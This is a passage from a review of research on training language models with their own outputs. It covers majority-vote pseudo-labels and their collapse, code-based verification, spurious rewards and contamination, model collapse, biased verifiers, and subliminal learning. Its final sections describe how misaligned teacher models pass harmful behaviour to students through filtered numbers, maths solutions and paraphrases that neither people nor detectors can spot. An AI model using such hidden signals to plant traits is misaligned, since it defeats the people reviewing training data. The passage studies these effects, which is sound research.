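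Wang and colleagues tracked a second collapse, of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Almost all the model's pseudo-labels were wrong from the start. The share of answers that agreed with the majority still rose steadily to nearly one, while accuracy fell to zero. Because accuracy began at only 0.8%, this run is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the damage. The same model's drop from 39.5% to 10.9% in the table above is a better indication of the size.

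Not every long run ends this way. When Shafayat and colleagues trained their model on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, accuracy levelled off and stayed there. They conjecture that with so few questions, the model soon gives the same answer every time it sees a given question. All the rewards in the group are then equal, so the model has nothing left to learn from. The AIME 2025 run suggests that a small set of questions isn't enough protection. Whether the model had many right answers to settle on probably matters more.

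### Replies that use only the model's own votes

One response is to abstain when the vote is close. Yan and colleagues give a positive label only to the most common answer, and only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. They also penalise answers that are both rare (under 12.5% of the votes) and written with above-average uncertainty, because they reason that wrong answers are easier to spot than right ones.

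Abstention helped most where votes were scattered. With 32 votes per question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 26.9% on AIME 2025, compared with 16.8% under plain voting. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, plain voting peaked at 14.5% and then degraded badly, while abstention reached 41.6%. But the smaller Qwen2.5-3B did worse with abstention on Minerva, at 29.5% against 33.5% with 64 votes, so abstention can also discard useful labels.

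Abstaining helps when the model is undecided, but not when it clearly favors a wrong answer. In the earlier example, the model answers correctly 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%. That wrong answer passes both tests because it has more than 37.5% of the votes and leads by 20 points. In the AIME 2025 collapse, agreement approached one, so the thresholds would have stopped filtering anything out well before the end.

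Wang and colleagues use a gentler version of the same idea, keeping every vote but making more cautious updates when agreement is low. They report that their method matches or beats the best of three rival methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test, though all four methods collapsed in two of those 24. The method held up well on the MMLU-Pro questions, where Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct ended at 45.3% instead of 10.9%.

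Co-Reward requires agreement between two votes by comparing the model's answers across different wordings of a question. This should filter out answers that depend on a quirk of the wording, but it will miss cases where the model makes the same error under both wordings. In the same experiments, Co-Reward collapsed in three of the 30 combinations, as often as plain voting did.

*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues against choosing a single answer as the label, because doing so discards most of the information in the spread of answers and because the right answer to a hard problem is often not the most common one. Both points are sound, but a reward rule that uses only the model's own answers can at best preserve the information in them. If nothing in the sample distinguishes a right minority answer from a wrong one, no way of counting the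 answers will identify the right one.

Shafayat and colleagues also took majority votes from the original model once and kept those labels fixed throughout training. This prevented the collapse and gave about the same accuracy as the peak reached with fresh votes. Fixed labels differ from question to question, so a model can't match them by answering "1" to everything. Labels that were wrong at the start stay wrong, but their number doesn't grow. Training on the easiest third of DAPO, the questions on which the original model's answers agreed most, also prevented collapse for as long as the experiment ran.

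Their other remedy was to stop training at the peak. Finding the peak required true answers to 1% of DAPO, or about 170 problems, because the reward was still rising at that point and couldn't be used to locate it.

### Checking the votes with code

In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) add evidence from outside the vote. In their method, T³RL, a second language model reads each answer, then writes and runs a short Python program meant to solve the problem. If the program's output matches the answer, that answer counts as verified and gets extra votes, typically five instead of one.

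Suppose a wrong answer has 30 of the 64 votes and the right one has 12. If the checker verifies 2 of the 30 and 8 of the 12, the wrong answer's total becomes 28 + (2 × 5) = 38 and the right one's becomes 4 + (8 × 5) = 44, so the right answer becomes the label. If the checker misreads the question as the model did and verifies all 30, the wrong answer gets 150 votes and wins by more than before.

On AIME 2024, T³RL raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 7.7% before training to 20.8%, while plain voting raised it to 15.8%. Liao and colleagues describe the improvement over plain voting as a relative gain of 31.6%, which is correct, but it amounts to one and a half more right answers on 30 questions. T³RL beat plain voting in all 15 comparisons, across five models and three sets of problems. Most of the gains were under three percentage points and within the variation between runs, so their consistency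 is more persuasive than any single gain.

How much of this evidence is really independent? The Python interpreter doesn't share the model's arithmetic slips. The program it runs, however, is a language model's reading of the question, and an interpreter will execute a misreading faithfully. The experiments separate the two to some extent. With a 1.5-billion-parameter checker that only read the answers and ran no code, accuracy was 18.3%, so running the code was worth another 2.5 points. When the model in training wrote its own checks, it reached only 16.7%. (For two other models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, self-written checks gave nearly the whole gain.)

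The checker was also often wrong. Only 25% to 39% of the answers it verified were right, depending on the model being trained. Its overall accuracy was about 73% to 75%, but a checker that rejected everything would have scored higher, because the figures imply that at most about a fifth of all the answers were right. Still, a verified answer was more likely to be right than an unverified one. This is probably why five votes worked better than discarding every unverified answer.

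A checker that is too weak does harm. Liao and colleagues tried one with half a billion parameters and got 32.0% on MATH-500, compared with 34.6% for plain voting. Some of the programs it wrote didn't run. Others just printed the model's answer, which the checker had just read, so they confirmed it whether or not it was right and gave the extra votes to the majority.

The method seems to work best when a tool can check answers exactly. On puzzles about two characters, each of whom always lies or always tells the truth, plain voting lowered a model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%. A checker that translated the puzzle into logical constraints and passed them to a solver raised it to 78.5%. When the experimenters gave the code interpreter to the model in training instead of using it to check answers, and rewarded the model by plain voting, the results were worse than with no tool at all, perhaps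 because faulty programs added errors that the vote then rewarded.

### Scores that rise without right labels

The main evidence for nearly all these methods is a rise in benchmark scores. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues showed that such gains can be weak evidence. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different rewards and measured the gain on MATH-500. Rewarding the model for matching true answers added 29.1 points, compared with 27.1 for majority votes and 24.1 for wrong labels. Random rewards added 21.4.

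Rewards like these often failed to improve Llama and OLMo models. Shao and colleagues think the Qwen model improved because training strengthened a habit it already had. It often wrote out its reasoning as computer code, without running it, and these answers were more accurate. The habit became more frequent even when the rewards were unrelated to whether the answers were correct.

Wu and colleagues, in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), suspect that Qwen's original training data contained the test questions (contamination). When they gave the model the first 60% of a MATH-500 question, it could complete the rest word for word more than half the time. It could do this for almost none of the questions in a test published after its release. They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. True rewards improved the model on these problems, but random or wrong rewards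 did not.

Both explanations could be true, since a model might have a useful habit and also remember the questions. Contamination doesn't seem to explain all the gains from majority votes. The AIME 2025 problems came out after Qwen2.5-Math-7B, yet Yan and colleagues found that plain voting with 64 votes raised the model's score on them from 4.6% to 19.0%. The Llama models' gains are better evidence than Qwen's that the votes carry information, because spurious rewards often failed with Llama.

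Part of the rise may have little to do with mathematics, however. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in Zuo and colleagues' experiments solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22.3% of the hardest. These scores are so close that the model was probably failing for some reason other than the difficulty of the mathematics. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens before training, against a limit of 3,072, and 624 afterward. Learning to finish within the limit and state the answer clearly would raise the score a lot, and a model could learn that from a wrong label as well as a right one.

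Starting scores also vary between studies. Liao and colleagues report that plain voting raised Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct from 4.4% to 40.0% on MATH-500. Yan and colleagues, who take their figures from an earlier study, report a rise from 24.7% to 27.8% for the same model. The gain was therefore about 36 points in one case and 3 in the other, mostly because the untrained model scored much lower in the first test set-up.

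A more direct way to check the pseudo-labels' accuracy is to compare them with the withheld answers. Zuo and colleagues did this for their best-known run, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B more than tripled its score on AIME 2024, and found that the share of correct labels rarely rose above half.

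## Models retrained on their own text, with and without a checker

A model can write whole passages for its successor to learn from, whereas pseudo-labels and majority votes supply only answers. If the successor then writes the text for a third model, small distortions can build up over the generations. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse, though they disagree about how severe it must be to qualify.

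### Nine generations of a small language model

In the best-known demonstration, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues took OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, and trained it further on wikitext2, a set of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on this dataset, used that model to write another, and continued to a ninth generation.

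They tested each model's perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between at each step, so lower is better. Training on the real articles lowered it from 115 to 34. Training on generated text alone then raised it "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean from 20 to 28 or by 20 to 28. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a review of research on collapse, read the curves in an earlier version of the paper as levelling off 12.5% to 50% above the first model. A rise from 20 to 28 would be 40%, so the first meaning seems more likely. On either reading, the later models kept much of what the real articles taught.

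In a second set-up, every generation also trained on a random tenth of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. These models trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the real text may not be the only reason the drop was small.

Most of the generated text became more typical of what the first model would write, while a small part became so odd that the first model would almost never have written it. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled but relevant sentences about architecture. The ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. When Shumailov and colleagues penalised repeated phrases to check whether this kind of repetition was causing the decline, perplexity doubled.

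### How rare text disappears

Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse to three sources of error: finite samples, models too limited to represent the data, and imperfect training procedures. Finite samples are enough on their own. Suppose one passage in 1,000 is a recipe in a regional dialect, and a model has learned this frequency exactly. The chance that a sample of 1,000 passages contains no such recipe is

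0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If the next model learns only from that sample, it learns a frequency of zero, and the recipes can't return in any later generation. If they survive, the sample may contain one, two or three of them. The next model learns their frequency from that count, and the sampling repeats. The chance that the recipes have disappeared is about 53% after two rounds, 63% after three and 84% after ten.

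On average, the recipes' share of the text stays the same from one round to the next. If there were 100 kinds of text as rare as this one, about 37 would vanish in the first round, but the other 63 would become more common on average, and together they would still make up about a tenth of the text. The error in each round is random, like the tired labeller's mistakes in the first section. Those mistakes cancelled because they were scattered around a fixed truth. Here each model is trained on the previous sample as if it were the truth, so the errors accumulate. A kind of text can recover from any frequency except zero, so variety only goes down.

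Increasing the sample from 1,000 passages to 10,000 cuts the chance of missing the recipes in one round from 37% to about 1 in 22,000. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) and several other works study how much data each round needs to prevent the decline. Adding fresh real text also helps. If 100 of every 1,000 passages came from the original source, a kind of text that had disappeared would have about a one in ten chance of returning each round.

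Neither calculation accounts for a model that systematically produces too little unusual text. Many methods of generating text have this effect because they favour likely words more strongly than the model's own probabilities do. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which follows several possible continuations and returns one of the most probable. This probably eliminated rare text faster than plain sampling would have, and a larger sample wouldn't have corrected it.

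### Adding synthetic text instead of replacing real text

The main experiment on OPT-125m discarded the real text after the first generation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping all the text. They trained language models of 9 to 126 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, so the "real" data was already synthetic. They trained each new generation from scratch, either on only the previous model's stories or on the original stories plus all those generated since.

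When new stories replaced the old ones, the smallest model's loss on held-out stories rose from 1.82 to 2.39 by the fourth generation and 2.91 by the tenth. When new stories were added to the old ones, the loss was 1.74 in the fourth generation, slightly below its starting value. The largest model showed the same pattern, with its loss rising from 1.71 to 2.23 under replacement and falling to 1.59 under addition.

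The improvements probably come from extra training. By the fourth generation the combined dataset was four times as large, so one pass through it took four times as many updates. But size alone doesn't explain the difference between the two methods. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the data but increased the number of synthetic stories to match, the smallest model's loss still rose to 2.18. When they replaced the data and used sampling that strongly favoured likely words, the loss reached 5.82 by the fourth generation instead of 2.39, which supports the suspicion about beam search.

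They explain the result with a simple case in which each model fits a linear formula to the previous model's noisy outputs. If the first model's average squared error is c, the error of the nth model is as follows.

| What each model trains on | Error of the nth model | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the latest synthetic data | c × n | 10c | 100c |
| Only the latest synthetic data, in growing amounts | c × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) | 2.9c | 5.2c |
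| All data so far, real and synthetic | c × (1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n²) | 1.55c | 1.63c |

The last sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The tenth batch of data, for example, makes up a tenth of the total when it arrives, so its noise moves the estimate by only a tenth as much as it would if that batch were the only data. Squaring that tenth gives the batch's contribution to the sum, one hundredth, and contributions that shrink this quickly add up to a finite total.

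The formula assumes that the noise in each batch is random and independent of the noise in earlier batches. If every model were biased in the same direction, the errors would not average out like this.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues report in their abstract that adding data avoids collapse, but in their test on photographs of faces the error kept rising with each generation, though much more slowly than when the data were replaced. The generated faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but glasses and accessories stopped appearing. The model could still reproduce glasses accurately in a photograph it was given. It seldom generated them, though, so a successor trained only on its output would have had little chance to learn about glasses.

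### Whether collapse is a practical worry

Researchers disagree about collapse partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, and the loss of rare content. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed because it had stopped rising.

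*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reports that mixing real and synthetic data generally doesn't prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. This is compatible with the bounded error reported by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, since a model can stop getting worse and still be worse than one trained on real data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) criticises adding data on these grounds, because the accumulated synthetic text can leave the final model worse than one that never used it. In the linear case above, the final error is up to 64% higher than the first model's.

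The remaining disagreement is about what developers do with training data in practice. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that developers keep their old data, collect more and filter it better. Under those conditions, the researchers expect no runaway error. They do expect models to lose some rare content, but can't say how much or how quickly. Two of them also worked on the TinyStories experiments, so their review isn't an independent check of that result.

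Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that complete collapse would be extremely slow. In the sampling example, if all 1,000 passages start out different, it takes about 2,000 rounds on average before every passage is a copy of the same one. They estimate that, with roughly one quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of collapse. This is a good answer to predictions that models will become useless, but rare content can disappear much sooner. The dialect recipes had a 37% chance of vanishing in the first round.

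Lambert is less worried. He associates the failures mostly with models that train on their own unfiltered, repetitive output, and he says that combining real data, several teacher models, deduplication and strong quality filters "largely avoids the collapse regime". He thinks leading developers can and should use synthetic data at scale. The evidence he describes comes mainly from the later stages of training, where a stronger model usually writes the text for a weaker one. This differs from a model learning repeatedly from its own output.

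Two papers from 2025 give his remedies some support but don't settle the matter. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* argues for using several different models, and addresses a narrowing of ideas as well as a decline in test scores. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* suggests that long-term stability may require fresh real data in each round, in which case a fixed archive of old text might not be enough.

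The largest language model in the two main experiments had about 126 million parameters, far fewer than the models people now use, and theory gives no simple rule for how the results would change with size. *Strong Model Collapse* predicts that larger models degrade more up to a certain size, after which they can become more robust. Concern about rare content therefore rests mostly on the mechanism, with some support from small experiments.

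### What a checker adds

Lambert's list includes filters, and most developers discard some of what their models write. A filter can help only if the output contains something better than the model's average, and Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does in *Beyond Model Collapse*. They trained a model to compute eigenvalues, a standard calculation on grids of numbers, and counted an answer as right if it was within 1% of the truth. The model's first answer was right 20.2% of the time. When it produced 50 candidates for each problem, at least one was right 60.4% of the time. But the candidate the model rated most probable was right only 19.2% of the time, so selecting by the model's own confidence was no better than taking its first answer.

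A verifier that can find a model's errors brings in information from outside the model, but real verifiers also make errors. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) worked out what happens when a model trains repeatedly on examples accepted by a slightly wrong verifier.

In their set-up, the model has to learn a list of numbers, θ*, that links inputs x to outputs y, apart from random noise. The verifier has its own version of those numbers, θ_c, which Yi and colleagues call its "knowledge center". It accepts a synthetic example if

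|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r × |x| + σ_c.

The verifier accepts an output that is close enough to its own prediction. The term σ_c allows for ordinary noise. The verifier's bias is the distance between θ_c and θ*. The smaller the radius r is, the fewer examples the verifier accepts. Yi and colleagues assume that the truth lies within r of the verifier's centre. The check is local because the verifier only accepts or rejects each example individually. The model trains on the accepted examples, then generates new ones for the verifier to check.

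### Towards the truth, then past it

Suppose the model has to learn an average whose true value is 1.0. The verifier accepts any number from 0.2 to 2.2, a range centred on 1.2, so its bias is 0.2. The first model had too little real data and estimates the average at 0.6.

The model generates a large set of numbers scattered around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 1, and the verifier accepts about 60% of them. The accepted range extends 1.6 above the model's estimate but only 0.4 below it, so the verifier removes more low numbers than high ones. The average of the accepted numbers, 1.03, becomes the next model's estimate. The table shows later rounds of this calculation, along with results for a more lenient verifier with the same centre.

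| Rounds of retraining | Estimate if the verifier accepts 0.2 to 2.2 | Estimate if the verifier accepts −0.8 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| 20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

Both estimates improve until they reach the true value of 1.0, then get worse and settle 0.2 away from it. The estimate takes longer to settle with the lenient verifier. The procedure has no way to stop the model when its estimate is correct. If a model estimated exactly 1.0, the stricter verifier would reject 21% of its numbers for being too low and 12% for being too high, and the estimate would move to 1.14 in the next round.

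The filter still reduces this model's error, from 0.4 to 0.2. If the first estimate had been 0.9, the same verifier would have doubled the error. In the long run, a biased verifier helps only a model that starts further from the truth than the verifier is.

The early gains are real because the verifier at first removes more error by reducing variance than it adds through bias. Two teams that start with different small samples might estimate 0.6 and 1.4. After one round with the stricter verifier, their estimates are 1.03 and 1.26. The gap between them shrinks from 0.8 to 0.23 because the verifier removes much of the variance that came from small samples. The verifier also adds bias, which moves their midpoint from 1.0 to 1.14. The average squared error still falls from 0.16 to 0.03. Further rounds have less variance to remove, and the bias keeps growing.

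Yi and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with many numbers at once. The average squared distance between the model and the verifier's centre after k rounds is at most

ρ²ᵏ × (the same distance at the start) + sampling noise,

where ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. The first part shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue. If the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the noise disappears as well, and the model converges to θ_c. The radius r changes the speed but not the destination. Without a verifier, larger samples can keep the model close to where it started, but nothing pulls it towards any particular value. Verified retraining therefore averages away the model's random error and puts the verifier's systematic error in its place.

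The theorem describes where the model's estimate ends up, but not how varied its outputs are, because the set-up fixes the amount of noise. In the example, the numbers accepted in the first round have a standard deviation of only about 0.53, but the next model still generates with a standard deviation of 1. If a model also learned its spread from the accepted examples, its outputs would quickly become less varied, even with an unbiased verifier.

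### Handwritten digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues first tested the theory in a simulation that matched its assumptions. Over 60 rounds, as the number of samples grew from 100 to 5,500, the estimates converged to the biased verifier's centre instead of the truth. They converged faster when the radius was smaller.

They then trained a small image generator on only 500 real pictures from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For the verifier, they trained a second network to distinguish real digits from generated ones. In every round they kept the 10% of generated pictures that the verifier rated most realistic and retrained the generator on them. They selected pictures separately for each digit, because otherwise the digits that are easiest to draw would have dominated the dataset.

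The measure of quality was the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when the statistics of generated and real pictures are more alike. After 40 rounds the best generator scored 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real pictures. Retraining without a verifier made the pictures much worse.

A generator given 500 real pictures nearly matched one given 60,000, but the best verifier had itself trained on those 60,000, so information about them reached the generator through the verifier's selections. When Yi and colleagues trained the verifier on fewer real pictures, the generator stopped improving earlier or began to get worse. Even with the best verifier, improvement levelled off. Yi and colleagues attribute this partly to the generator's limited starting data and partly to the verifier, which disproportionately rejected the kinds of picture that were hard for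 the generator to draw.

The third test used SmolLM2-135M, a 135-million-parameter language model, on XSUM, a collection of news articles with short human-written summaries. The model first trained on an eighth of the collection. In each of 15 rounds it then summarised the training articles, and the experimenters kept the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the human ones for it to train on next. Scores rose in the early rounds and then stabilised. When the model trained on its unfiltered summaries instead, scores fluctuated around the starting level, so it didn't collapse.

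This is decent evidence that a good filter produces early gains and a later plateau. It can't show drift away from the truth, because overlap with human summaries was both the filter and the test, so a bias in that measure would have raised the score. The simulation and the decline under weak verifiers on MNIST are the clearest evidence of drift.

A recommendation system shows a similar limit with a check that takes fewer resources. In *Can Recommender Systems Teach Themselves?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model that predicts what shoppers will choose next also generates plausible shopping histories and adds them to the real ones. It keeps an invented purchase only if, taking that purchase into account, it still ranks at least one of the shopper's real remaining purchases highly. The model does the ranking, but the real purchases provide some independent evidence. The paper reports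 steady gains on shopping and restaurant data. Its analysis also predicts a limit to these gains, because the benefit of each round shrinks as the model improves, while the harm from bad histories that pass the check does not. If too many pass, the guarantee of stability no longer holds.

### Selecting correct answers and selecting preferred ones

Feng and colleagues also prove that an imperfect verifier can be good enough, and their result is more optimistic than that of Yi and colleagues. They consider examples with two possible labels, some of them wrong. The verifier keeps a fraction φ of the correctly labelled examples and a fraction ψ of the wrongly labelled ones. With unlimited data, the model trained on what remains becomes perfectly accurate as long as the original share of wrong labels is below

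1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

If wrong labels outnumber right ones after filtering, the model learns the exact opposite of the truth. With a verifier that keeps 90% of the right labels and 30% of the wrong ones, this happens only when more than 75% of the labels in the original dataset are wrong.

Feng and colleagues differ from Yi and colleagues because the two groups make different assumptions about the errors. Feng and colleagues assume that the verifier judges each example independently, and they describe its quality by two average rates. Like Youden's J, those averages are adequate only if wrong labels are scattered. A verifier that misread the dialect in the same way as the second labeller in the first section would keep all his labels, so φ and ψ would both be 1 and the threshold would be 50%. Because only 10% of his labels are wrong, the formula would predict a perfect abuse filter, but the real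 filter would fail on the dialect. Yi and colleagues make a related objection, that treating synthetic data as noisy labels ignores how a model's errors depend on its inputs. In their own analysis, the errors come from the model itself, and performance changes gradually with the verifier's bias instead of switching between perfect and useless.

In both analyses, a verifier's quality depends more on its errors than on its general ability. When Feng and colleagues trained a model on selected news summaries written by Llama 2, the model did worse when the newer Llama 3 selected the summaries than when Llama 2 did.

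People who share a model's pictures or text online usually post the outputs they like best, often without selecting for correctness, and those outputs end up in the next training set. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied repeated training on outputs chosen this way in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. According to Yi and colleagues' summary of the result, the model ends up producing only the outputs with the highest reward, which maximises average satisfaction but causes diversity to collapse.

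A small preference is enough to cause this. Suppose a model writes equally often in a plain style and an ornate one, and that people shown one of each choose the plain version 60% of the time. In every round, people see random pairs of outputs and keep the one they prefer, and the next model learns from what they kept. If p is the share of plain text, the next share is

p + 0.2 × p × (1 − p).

The plain style grows from 50% to 55% after one round, 89% after ten and nearly 99% after twenty. Four people in ten preferred the ornate style, and it has almost disappeared. No passage in the data was wrong, and every choice honestly reported what someone liked, so a reviewer reading the passages one by one would have found nothing to reject. (Reinforcement learning can narrow a model in a similar way.)

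This narrowing differs from the loss of the dialect recipes, which disappeared by chance and would probably have survived in a larger sample. A larger sample makes the drift towards plain text more predictable. The drift also differs from the convergence in Yi and colleagues' theorem, because it can happen even when the verifier makes no mistakes.

Ferbach and colleagues take people's preferences as fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets them change along with the model, since people may come to like what they see most often. Preferences can then drift while the model also loses diversity. Both analyses find that real data stabilises the process. In the example, if half of the training text in each round came from the original, evenly divided source, the share of plain text would level off at about 55%.

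## Traits passed on through unrelated synthetic data

Synthetic text can change a model by leaving things out, and it can also pass on a trait that it never mentions. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on lists of numbers generated by a second model, and the first model picked up the second's preference for owls. A peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

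### Owls in lists of numbers

The main experiment starts with two copies of one model, here from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family.

1. Give the first copy a standing instruction that it loves owls. This copy is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers.
3. Discard every reply that isn't a plain list of numbers in a fixed format.
4. Train the second copy, which never sees the instruction, on the remaining lists. This copy is the student.
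5. Ask the student about its favourite animal in many different ways.

Students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's press release about the work, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A student whose teacher had no favourite named the same animal or tree 12% of the time, so training on numbers alone doesn't produce the preference.

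A reviewer would find nothing wrong with any single list of numbers, as with the plain and ornate passages in the previous section. The teacher's preference affects only how often certain numbers follow others, and the student learns those frequencies.

More harmful traits passed from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used misaligned teachers, models whose earlier training had led them to give harmful answers on many subjects. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from one teacher's lists, but the student still began to give harmful answers. Another misaligned teacher, which had learned to write insecure code, produced worked solutions to maths problems. The researchers kept only solutions with the right answer and harmless-looking reasoning. The student trained on them still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. This result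 is the most relevant to ordinary training, because developers commonly filter a model's solutions for correctness and train on what remains. Traits also passed through computer code.

Cloud and colleagues couldn't find the traits by reading the data. Language models couldn't reliably detect the traits either, whether the researchers asked them to classify the data or gave them many examples in their prompts.

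Whether the trait transferred depended on the base model, the model from which the student's training starts. Numbers generated by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. If the numbers had contained a hidden reference to owls, they should have affected both. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because both started from the same partly trained model.

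### Paraphrases that contradict the preference

In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested ordinary sentences rather than lists of numbers, which are unusual training material. They told the teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love a particular animal, then asked it to paraphrase 1,000 sentences about subjects such as microscopes and software. The paraphrases had to keep the original meaning.

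A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness, and the researchers kept only those above 0.95 out of 1. They also removed paraphrases containing words linked to the animal, such as "ocean" for dolphins. A third model rechecked a sample of the accepted paraphrases and rejected about 2%. The student, another GPT-4.1 nano, then trained on 10,000 of the paraphrases.

In a second test, the original sentences were insulting descriptions of the teacher's favourite animal, such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures." The table shows how much more often these students named the animal than students whose teacher had no favourite did.

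| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Hostile sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |
| Owl | +3.6 points (not significant) | not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 points | not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 points | not tested |

The hostile sentences constantly mention dolphins, but there is no clear evidence that this alone made "dolphin" a more likely answer. When a teacher with no favourite animal paraphrased the sentences, its student named dolphins 34.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% before training, a difference that could be chance.

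Some paraphrases softened the message. For example, the teacher changed a recommendation to reallocate dolphin budgets into one to redirect funds towards dolphins. Gisler and colleagues found seven such changes in the dolphin sample, or 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases they checked, which seems too few to explain an 18-point rise. But they didn't have people rate the paraphrases for faithfulness, so subtler differences remain possible.

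The dolphin and eagle results are fairly convincing because they appeared with both kinds of sentence. The elephant and wolf results are weaker than their significance tests suggest, because those tests measure only the variation between the 50 questions. A second training run could have given a different result.

### Why imitation moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that explains part of the effect. It applies when the teacher and student start with the same weights, the adjustable numbers inside a model. If the student then takes one small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs, its weights also move towards the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about.

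A toy model has two weights, a and b, which both start at zero. Its owl score, 3a + b, measures its preference for owls, and its number score, a − b, summarizes its habits with numbers. Training the teacher to prefer owls moves the weights in the direction that raises the owl score fastest, for example to a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. The owl score rises to 1.0, and the number score also changes, to 0.2, because it depends on the same weights.

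The student starts from zero and learns only to match the number score of 0.2. The smallest change that achieves this sets a = 0.1 and b = −0.1, which also raises its owl score to 0.2. The student acquires a fifth of the teacher's preference without any training on owls.

The general argument has the same form. Let d be the teacher's change in weights, and let J record how strongly each output on the training data responds to each weight. For small changes, the teacher's outputs move by about Jd. If the student reduces the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step is ηJᵀJd, where η sets the size of the step. Multiplying this step by d shows whether it points the teacher's way:

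d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so the student's first step never points away from the teacher. To this approximation, the step makes no progress in the teacher's direction only if the teacher's change had no effect on these outputs. The sign of the link between owls and numbers doesn't matter, because if liking owls had lowered the number score, the student would have learned to lower its own score, and its liking for owls would still have risen.

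The trait transfers because both models connect owls and numbers in the same way. Suppose the student's number score were b − a instead. To match the teacher's 0.2, the student would move to a = −0.1 and b = 0.1, and its owl score would fall to −0.2. Models with different starting weights have different accidental connections, so imitation could strengthen or weaken the trait. This is probably why the effect mostly disappears when the teacher and student have different base models.

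### From one step to a full training run

The theorem covers a single small training step, but real training takes thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) therefore treats it as a local result, which doesn't guarantee that later steps keep moving the student towards the teacher.

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tracked the later training steps of a small network that recognises handwritten digits, basing their experiment on one by Cloud and colleagues. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher and student start from the same weights. The teacher learns to recognise digits, while the student sees only random noise and learns to match the teacher's three spare outputs. Over 100 runs, students recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared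 with 10% for guessing.

At each step, the researchers compared the direction of the student's training with the direction that would have improved its digit recognition. The two were nearly unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). But the overlap was positive in 78% of steps, and its effect accumulated. When the researchers removed any positive overlap, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the spare outputs just as well.

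This is strong evidence that the small overlap causes the transfer, at least in a small network. The method has limited use as a remedy, because calculating the overlap requires examples of the trait, here labelled digits. A milder remedy, which holds the student close to its starting point early in training, lowered accuracy only to 49%.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive a similar explanation separately, and part of their derivation extends to many steps. They also explain that noise works better than real pictures in this experiment because it activates more of the network, so the spare outputs contain more information about the teacher.

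### What happens inside a language model

In language models, the transfer of traits seems to depend on only a small part of the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that Schrodi and colleagues traced it to "divergence tokens", the rare tokens where teachers with different preferences would make different predictions. Excluding these tokens from training removed most of the effect.

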